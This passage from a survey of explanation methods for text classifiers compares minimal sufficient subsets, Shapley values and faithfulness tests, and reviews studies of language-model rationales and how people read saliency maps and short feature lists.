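|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | {t1} and {t2, t3} | None |
| 0.70 | {t1, t2} | {t1, t3} |
| 0.80 | {t1, t2} | None |
| 0.90 | {t1, t2, t3} | None |
| 0.95 | {t1, t2, t3, t4} | None |

Someone still has to choose τ, but τ is easier to justify than a number of tokens. If the user wants to know why the model assigned a label, τ can be the probability at which it assigns that label.

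The procedure misses {t1, t3} at 0.70 because its subsets never share a token. Carter and colleagues impose this rule to limit the computation and the number of subsets. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a beer review, "Tastes good, refreshing", where "Tastes" with either adjective is enough for the predicted taste score. The procedure would report only one of these pairs because both contain "Tastes".

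Carter and colleagues proved that removing any one token from a subset their method finds lowers the output below the threshold τ, and that masking all the subsets together changes the decision. The first result does not rule out a smaller sufficient set, because when tokens interact, removing one may change the prediction and removing a second may restore it.

The search takes a lot of computation. For a text of p tokens, finding the first subset takes about p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model, which is 10,585 for a beer review of 145 words and about 300,000 for a film review of 774 tokens. Running many masked copies at once saves time but not computation. The copies are also mostly blank, so a subset may be sufficient only because the model behaves oddly on such input.

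Carter and colleagues tested the method on a network that rated the aroma of beers from reviews. For comparison, they built rationales by adding tokens in the order given by LIME, Integrated Gradients or masking single tokens, until the output reached the same threshold. These rationales were significantly longer than the method's own. When every method was given the same number of tokens, the other methods' rationales often fell far short of the threshold. The sentences that human annotators had marked also often failed to preserve the network's decision.

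The number of tokens needed to reach a threshold can also be used to test a ranking. At τ = 0.60, attribution A needs one token and B needs two, because B ranks t2 first. At τ = 0.90, A needs three tokens and C needs all five. But A ties with C at 0.60 and with B at 0.90, so testing at a single threshold can miss errors, just as testing at a single length can.

### Two tokens, either of which suffices

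Suppose a text contains two tokens, a and b. One model outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Another outputs 1 only if both are present.

| Measure | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Effect of removing one token | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
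| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values average a token's effect over the orders in which the tokens could be added. In the first model, whichever token is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing. In the second model, the token added last contributes 1. Each token therefore scores 0.5 in both models, so the scores don't show whether the tokens are interchangeable or jointly necessary. The full list of minimal sufficient subsets does show this, but if a tool reports only {a} for the first model, the reader can't tell whether b would also be sufficient alone or has no effect.

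Even tests that use the scores of all tokens disagree about the first model. A soft test keeps or removes whole tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. The comprehensiveness test favours scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which lower the output by 0.25 on average, over scores of 1 and 0, which never lower it because b always remains. The sufficiency test favours the scores of 1 and 0, which preserve all of the output, while the equal scores preserve 0.75 of it on average.

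Camburu and colleagues conclude that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation in terms of its input. Shapley values measure how much each token matters on average over many altered versions of the text. A minimal sufficient subset contains just enough tokens to produce the prediction on this particular text. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls Shapley values neighbourhood explanations and minimal sufficient subsets pointwise explanations.

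One of their examples is a model that gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9 and the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very", even though the model doesn't check for "nice" once it has found "very good".

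Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual tests, favour different rationales in this example. A two-token rationale based on the Shapley values contains "good" and "nice", while the minimal subset contains "very" and "good". Comprehensiveness favours the Shapley rationale because removing it leaves only "very" and lowers the output by 0.9, whereas removing the minimal subset leaves "nice" and lowers the output by only 0.2. Sufficiency favours the minimal subset, which preserves the full 0.9, while the Shapley rationale gives 0.7. The minimal subset is enough for a user who asks which words produced the 0.9, but it omits "nice", which matters to a user who wants to know what the model would rely on without those words.

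Sometimes neither kind of explanation is adequate. Another of their models adds up the scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste. For a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the smell and the taste cancel out, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance" and omits two of the three aspects the model considered. The Shapley values include both omitted aspects, but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, although the model treats the two alike.

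Altered text can distort both Shapley values and subset explanations. One model rates only the smell and attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", removing "Tastes" makes the model attach "horrible" to the smell. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", the word that actually determined the rating. The subset explanation correctly picks "peculiar" and "smell". For a model that rates only the taste, "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" produces a spurious second subset, made up of "Tastes" and the second "amazing". The Shapley values are more informative here, at 0.42 for the first "amazing", which is the relevant one, and 0.08 for the second.

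### The dispute over irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) go further in *Explainability is NOT a Game* and argue that Shapley values give misleading explanations. They use a stricter kind of minimal sufficient subset, which must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such subset and irrelevant otherwise. In the five-token example, where a token can only be present or absent, the stricter definition agrees with the masking definition because no token counts against the class.

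Their example has four features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the input 0, 0, 0, 0, it outputs 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 1. This is the only minimal set of features that does so, which makes feature 1 irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value, 0.1719, is larger in magnitude than that of each relevant feature, −0.1198.

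Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. Their headline percentages count a function if the problem occurs for at least one of its 16 inputs. Dividing their counts by the total number of inputs gives lower rates:

| Problem | Functions affected | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
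| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones by Shapley value. The proof does not show how often this happens in trained text classifiers, which are not a random sample of all possible functions.

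The journal version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a simpler example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For other students it is 0, unless they study arts, in which case it is 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, only honours status matters for the prediction of 1. But if all combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 0.083 for the urban household and −0.5 for science.

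Honours status gets 0 because its effects cancel. When the field of study is unknown, honours status lowers the expected number of activities, since the other students average 1.83. When the field is known to be science, it raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1. The score correctly summarizes changes in an average, but it poorly explains why the model predicted 1.

The same reply applies to the four-feature example. The average output over all inputs is 3/16, and it rises to 3/8 when feature 1 is fixed at 0, because the model outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0. The positive Shapley value reflects this rise. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate an argument based on the value's sign and reject it, because feature 1 plays no part in producing the output of 0 or in changing it. That is a strong argument against using Shapley values to decide which features are relevant in their sense, but it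 doesn't show that the values are wrong about average outputs.

They also quote earlier authors who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0. But the underlying axiom covers only features that never change the average output, whichever other features are fixed. Feature 1 does change it, so the axiom doesn't apply, but the promise would still mislead a user who took it literally.

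Later papers from the same line of work make a narrower criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the characteristic function, which assigns a value to each set of features, rather than to Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025) does the same and proposes a corrected score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant.

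A simple function fixes both examples by giving a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 0 and the three relevant features score one third each. Honours status scores 1 and the student's other features score 0. But in the two-token case, a and b still get 0.5 each under both models, so even scores that separate relevant from irrelevant features can't show whether two tokens are interchangeable or jointly necessary.

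*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also connects the two approaches by deriving a lower bound on the Shapley value of a whole set of features. In the model where either token is enough, a and b get the full value of 1 when treated as a single unit.

Computation is another obstacle. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) accepts that SHAP scores have theoretical drawbacks and suggests related measures, but notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers. Computing any score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant features would mean solving this problem, and no efficient general method is known. Text makes the problem harder. If a subset fixes 20 words of a 145-word review and the vocabulary has 30,000 words, there are about 10^560 ways to fill the other positions. A guarantee would have to hold for all of them, including those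 that contradict the selected words, so a short subset will rarely qualify. The masking definition is much easier to check, but it gives no such guarantee.

### Words that a language model quotes

People can also ask a language model which words its answer was based on. The model lists or quotes a few words and gives no scores for the rest. Nothing ensures that these words are sufficient or minimal, because the model produces the list in the same way as any other text. The number of words also depends on the model and the prompt, so a fair test has to control for length.

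Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* by asking each model for exactly as many words as human annotators had marked in the text. They then masked those words and measured the flip rate, the percentage of texts whose predicted label changed. The table shows the results for e-SNLI after they fine-tuned the models on the task.

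| Model | Quoted words | Random words | Input × gradient | Human rationale | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 27.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 26.7 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3 | 28.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 81.3 |

For two of the three models, masking random words changed more predictions than masking the words the model had quoted. But the quoted words did better than random ones on FEVER and on a set of medical workers' biographies. On each of the three datasets, at least one attribution method did better than the quoted words.

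The length control was imperfect, though. It prevented any method from masking more words than the annotators had marked, but the models sometimes listed the wrong number of words or words that were not in the text. If they listed too few valid words, the test masked less text for the quotations than for the random selections, which would lower the quotations' flip rate. These small models are also several generations old.

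The models had to be fine-tuned for the test to be of much use. Before fine-tuning, masking the whole text changed the labels Mistral and Llama 2 gave on e-SNLI and FEVER in less than 2 per cent of cases, so even an accurate explanation could not look faithful.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, studied how the language of an explanation affects the evidence a model quotes. They gave models texts in Hindi and other languages and asked for an explanation in either the same language or English. The quotations always stayed in the language of the text. For Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi e-SNLI pairs, masking the quoted words changed 71.9 per cent of predictions when the explanation was in Hindi and 46.1 per cent when it was in English. Keeping only the quoted words preserved 25.3 per cent of predictions with Hindi explanations and 38.7 per cent with English ones.

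A difference in length alone is unlikely to explain this result, because shorter quotations would normally change fewer predictions when masked but also preserve fewer when kept. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the model justified its answer after the fact. The two-token case suggests another possibility, that the model quoted real evidence and left out a second copy of it.

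*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared the effect of deleting cited passages with that of deleting random ones. Three predictors used a clinical trial's registered plan to predict whether the trial would finish or stop early. Two were language models, which each quoted up to five pieces of evidence for their predictions. The third was a probe, a simple linear model that used 162 concepts detected by a sparse autoencoder and cited the passages where its five most influential concepts appeared. For each of 250 plans, Shen deleted the cited passages and, separately, the same number of random passages, with a total length within 25 per cent of that of the cited ones. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability.

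| Predictor | Cited passages deleted | Random passages deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 |

Without the random passages, deepseek-v4-flash would have seemed to give the most faithful explanations, but its predictions also changed a lot when Shen deleted passages it had not cited. The probe's advantage did not carry over to a second task, estimating the number of participants, where all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9.

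The random passages were on average 80 to 89 per cent as long as the cited ones, which favours the cited passages. If the effect of a deletion were proportional to its length, correcting for this would reduce the ratio for GPT-5.6-terra from 1.2 to between 0.96 and 1.07, so its quotations might be no better than chance. The language models also tended to give round numbers. Every probability from deepseek-v4-flash was a multiple of 5 per cent, which helps to explain why deleting the passages it cited left 37 per cent of its predictions unchanged. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the language models' quotations could not be matched to any passage in the plan.

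Because the probe is linear, its explanations also show how much a short selection can leave out. For one study of rectal cancer, the five listed concepts multiplied the odds of early termination by 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78. Together these factors give odds of 0.55, or a probability of 0.36. The probe's actual probability was 0.52, so it predicted that the trial would stop early. The difference came from 30 weaker concepts, which together multiplied the odds by 1.92. Shen reports their combined factor on a separate line below the five. Without that line, a reader would have expected the opposite prediction.

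## Must an explanation be scored in the form in which it is shown?

Zhao and Aletras separate the choice of an attribution method from the choice of how to display its output. A developer would first use the scores of all tokens to find the most faithful method for a given model and task, and only then decide whether to show users a few top words or a full saliency map. That decision would depend on practical matters, such as screen space and how much time users have to read.

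The argument treats faithfulness as a relation between the attribution scores and the model, neither of which changes when some scores are hidden from the reader. The same scores might appear as three words on a phone and as a full map in a developer's tool, and they would be equally accurate in both. If the choice of method depended on the display, a designer who raised the number of highlighted words from one to three might also have to replace the method. In the five-token example, that change would mean replacing C with B.

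Huang and Chan score whole attributions, but in their examples they mark only the top 10 per cent of tokens for each method, to make the examples easier to read. For a long film review, they print only the sentence with the decisive phrase, "very little positive". Their own method, Grad-ELLM, marks the phrase, while the other methods tend to mark isolated words such as "positive", which by itself suggests the opposite.

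Huang and Chan designed Grad-ELLM to give well-proportioned scores over the whole text. They also acknowledge that it may do less well on tests that depend on the order of a few top tokens. This limitation matters for their examples, which show readers only the top tokens.

### What a short list tells the reader

A reader who sees three highlighted words will assume they are the three that mattered most. The reader can't see the scores of the other words, so the accuracy of those scores doesn't help. The method that is best over all tokens may not be the best at picking the three most important.

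This happens with attributions B and C. C has the lower infidelity, the squared-error score over all tokens, so a developer choosing by this score would pick C. But if only three words were shown, C would show the useless t5 in place of t3, while B would show the right three. B's error is that it swaps the scores of t1 and t2, which readers would not see if all three words were highlighted in the same colour.

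The objection does not apply to a perfect attribution of an additive model, because A's top tokens are the best possible selection at every length. Real attributions, however, contain errors. When words interact, even exact scores can give a poor selection, as Shapley values did for the review that called a film both "nice" and "very good".

### A check in two steps

Someone who wants to keep the two decisions separate can reply that the developer can test the displayed words separately:

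1. Score the candidate attribution methods over all tokens on a sample of texts, and choose the best one.
2. Take exactly the words that a reader will see, and compute their comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Compare the results with those for random selections of the same size and for the words that the rejected methods would have shown.

The second step needs a rationale length, which Zhao and Aletras wanted to avoid. But here the length is the number of words on the screen, and nobody has to assume that the model relied on that many words.

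In the example, C's three words have a comprehensiveness of 0.60, above the average of 0.45 for random selections. The problem appears when they are compared with B's words, which score 0.70.

These scores still don't show which of C's words is at fault. To find out, the developer can remove the displayed words from the full text one at a time, and give each word to the model alone. Removing t5 leaves the probability at 0.95, and t5 alone gives 0.20, the same as an empty text. The developer can therefore drop t5 from the display, which leaves t1 and t2, the best pair.

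Both of these tests are necessary because words interact. The removal test misses interchangeable words, and the test of single words misses those that work only together. Even used together, the tests can miss a relevant word. If any two of three words are enough for the model's prediction, removing one doesn't change the prediction, and one alone isn't enough to produce it.

For a display of six words and 50 random selections, the second step takes 116 runs of the model: two for the full and empty texts, two for the displayed words as a set, 12 for the individual words and 100 for the random selections. Each rejected method adds two more runs. A developer could reduce the computation by checking only a sample of texts.

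As with other uses of hard erasure, the model's output may change because the shortened text is unusual. The check also stops being independent if the developer uses it to pick the highest-scoring method for each text. But if B's words beat C's on most texts at the displayed length, the developer has a good reason to use B for the short list, even if C is better over all tokens. The objection is therefore partly right, because scoring the whole input is not enough to decide which method should supply a short list.

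A simpler measure needs no further runs of the model but answers a different question. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, define the coverage of a display as

coverage = (sum of the absolute scores of the displayed words) / (sum of the absolute scores of all words).

When three words are shown, coverage is 0.70 / 0.75 = 93 per cent for A, B and C, but C's three words account for only 0.60 / 0.75 = 80 per cent of the true contributions. Coverage is calculated from the attribution scores themselves, so it can show that a display leaves out much of an attribution, but not that the attribution is wrong. Kamp and colleagues point out that a fixed length may exclude a token that scored almost as high as the last one shown, and this can happen even when coverage is high.

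### How people read short rationales

Many designers of select-then-predict models assume that the shortest rationale is the easiest to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), using 100 film reviews. They trained models to select 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of each review. They then showed 110 crowd workers only the selected words, with dots replacing the rest, and asked them to guess whether the review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also showed workers random words covering the same share of a review. No worker saw the same review twice.

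At a length of 10 per cent, people guessed correctly 61 per cent of the time with the models' rationales and 63 per cent with random words. Longer rationales were more useful. At 40 per cent, people's F1 scores were 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random words. The gains levelled off around that length, but most earlier work on the same dataset had extracted only 10 to 30 per cent of the text.

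The predictor in these models receives only the rationale, so even the shortest rationales showed readers exactly which words it was given. Yet the shortest rationales helped readers no more than random words did. The study is a limited test of how well people understand a model, because it included only reviews that the model had classified correctly, and readers could succeed by judging the review for themselves. It also covered only one dataset and one kind of model.

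A short rationale can also misrepresent the text it comes from. Shen and colleagues give the example of a selector that picks "life affirming" and leaves out the "not" before it. The rationale correctly shows what the predictor received, but a reader who takes it as a summary of the review will misunderstand the review. Shen and colleagues recommend warning users about such risks, since their own rationales left out 50 to 90 per cent of the words.

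### How people read saliency maps

A full saliency map shows a score for every token, but readers can still misjudge the scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 shaded sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. They assigned the shades at random, so the ratings could reveal how people read a map without influence from a real model or attribution method.

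The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ones, which suggests that people's ratings partly reflected their own view of what ought to matter. Ratings also drifted upwards during the experiment.

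In their comments, some readers distinguished sharply between words with very pale shading and words that seemed to have none, although the scores had no such break. In effect, they turned the full map into their own selection of words.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Apart from the shade itself, only word length affected the ratings in all three experiments. In the last one, they also tried two other displays. Bar charts removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to correct for expected misreadings removed the upward drift but created a different word-length bias. Most of the other effects remained.

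*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that how important a word seems depends on how its neighbours are marked, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. Cutting a saliency map down to its top words may therefore change how readers judge the words that remain.

Feldhus and colleagues compared heat maps and extracted rationales with written summaries of the attribution scores. Their ten participants, who all had a background in computational linguistics, generally found the summaries easier to understand than the other two displays. Summaries by the language model GPT-3.5 got the highest ratings and helped participants most in guessing the classifier's predictions, but they sometimes misreported the scores. For one news article, GPT-3.5 described "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words.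 Summaries built from fixed templates could not make this kind of mistake, but participants found them less helpful.

It is still unclear whether full maps or short selections serve people better, and Huang and Chan observe that this is hard to determine without standard measures or large user studies. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes a study that used both formats. Participants saw a heat map next to a masked version of the image and had to name the object. MorphoSHAP explains a prediction with a compact region, and for the other methods the researchers selected top pixels until they covered the same area. Matching the area makes the comparison between methods fairer, but because participants saw the map and the selection together, the study can't show which format helped them more.

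### Six features for fraud analysts

Two studies tested short lists of features in professional work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts reviewed online payments that were hard for a model to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features, out of 111, with the largest attribution scores and used colour to show whether each raised or lowered the risk.

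In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15 per cent of the payments instead of 50, and the main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Some lists contained random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. TreeInterpreter and the version of SHAP in these studies are both attribution methods for models made of decision trees.

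| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0 | 56.3 |
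| With irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7 | 62.2 |

In 2021, accuracy was higher with explanations than with the risk score alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the analysts did best with only the data. In 2022, the explanations did not significantly change the revenue lost, and the three real methods as a group made the analysts slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations. The analysts rated the random and irrelevant lists as poorer information, but their decisions with those lists were no worse.

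Both studies always showed six features, so they didn't test whether a longer or shorter list would have worked better. The analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results.

### Where readers and faithfulness meet

Studies of readers test how people use a displayed explanation, so they can't establish whether the scores behind it match the model. The first experiment by Schuff and colleagues had no model for the scores to match. In the 2022 fraud study, analysts performed about as well with random features as with SHAP, so a faithfulness test based on their performance would have rated the two about equally. The lack of benefit doesn't prove that SHAP's scores were unfaithful either, because the model may have picked up signals the analysts already used, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

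Schuff and colleagues point out that a display can also mislead when the scores behind it are faithful. Suppose t1 is the word "bad" and t2 is "tiresome". Attribution A correctly gives "bad" twice the score of "tiresome", but the longer word has a larger coloured area, so readers may think the two mattered almost equally. The two-step check measures how the model responds to the words, not how people read the shading, so finding such errors requires a test with readers.

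An experiment can test how an explanation's faithfulness affects readers by keeping the form of the display the same and varying only its accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that earlier comparisons of attribution methods could not isolate this effect, because the methods' maps also differed in appearance and in how much they highlighted. They therefore simulated an AI that sorted line charts into two classes according to a pattern in one part of the chart. The explanation highlighted a region that overlapped with the true one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at only one of these levels. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

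People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. Accuracy did not fall further between 70 and 55 per cent, and the comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

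A small improvement in a faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to readers, although this experiment used charts and a single artificial task. The experiment also gives developers a reason not to rely on users to notice unfaithful explanations, because participants' ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI's answers only when the explanations were fully correct.
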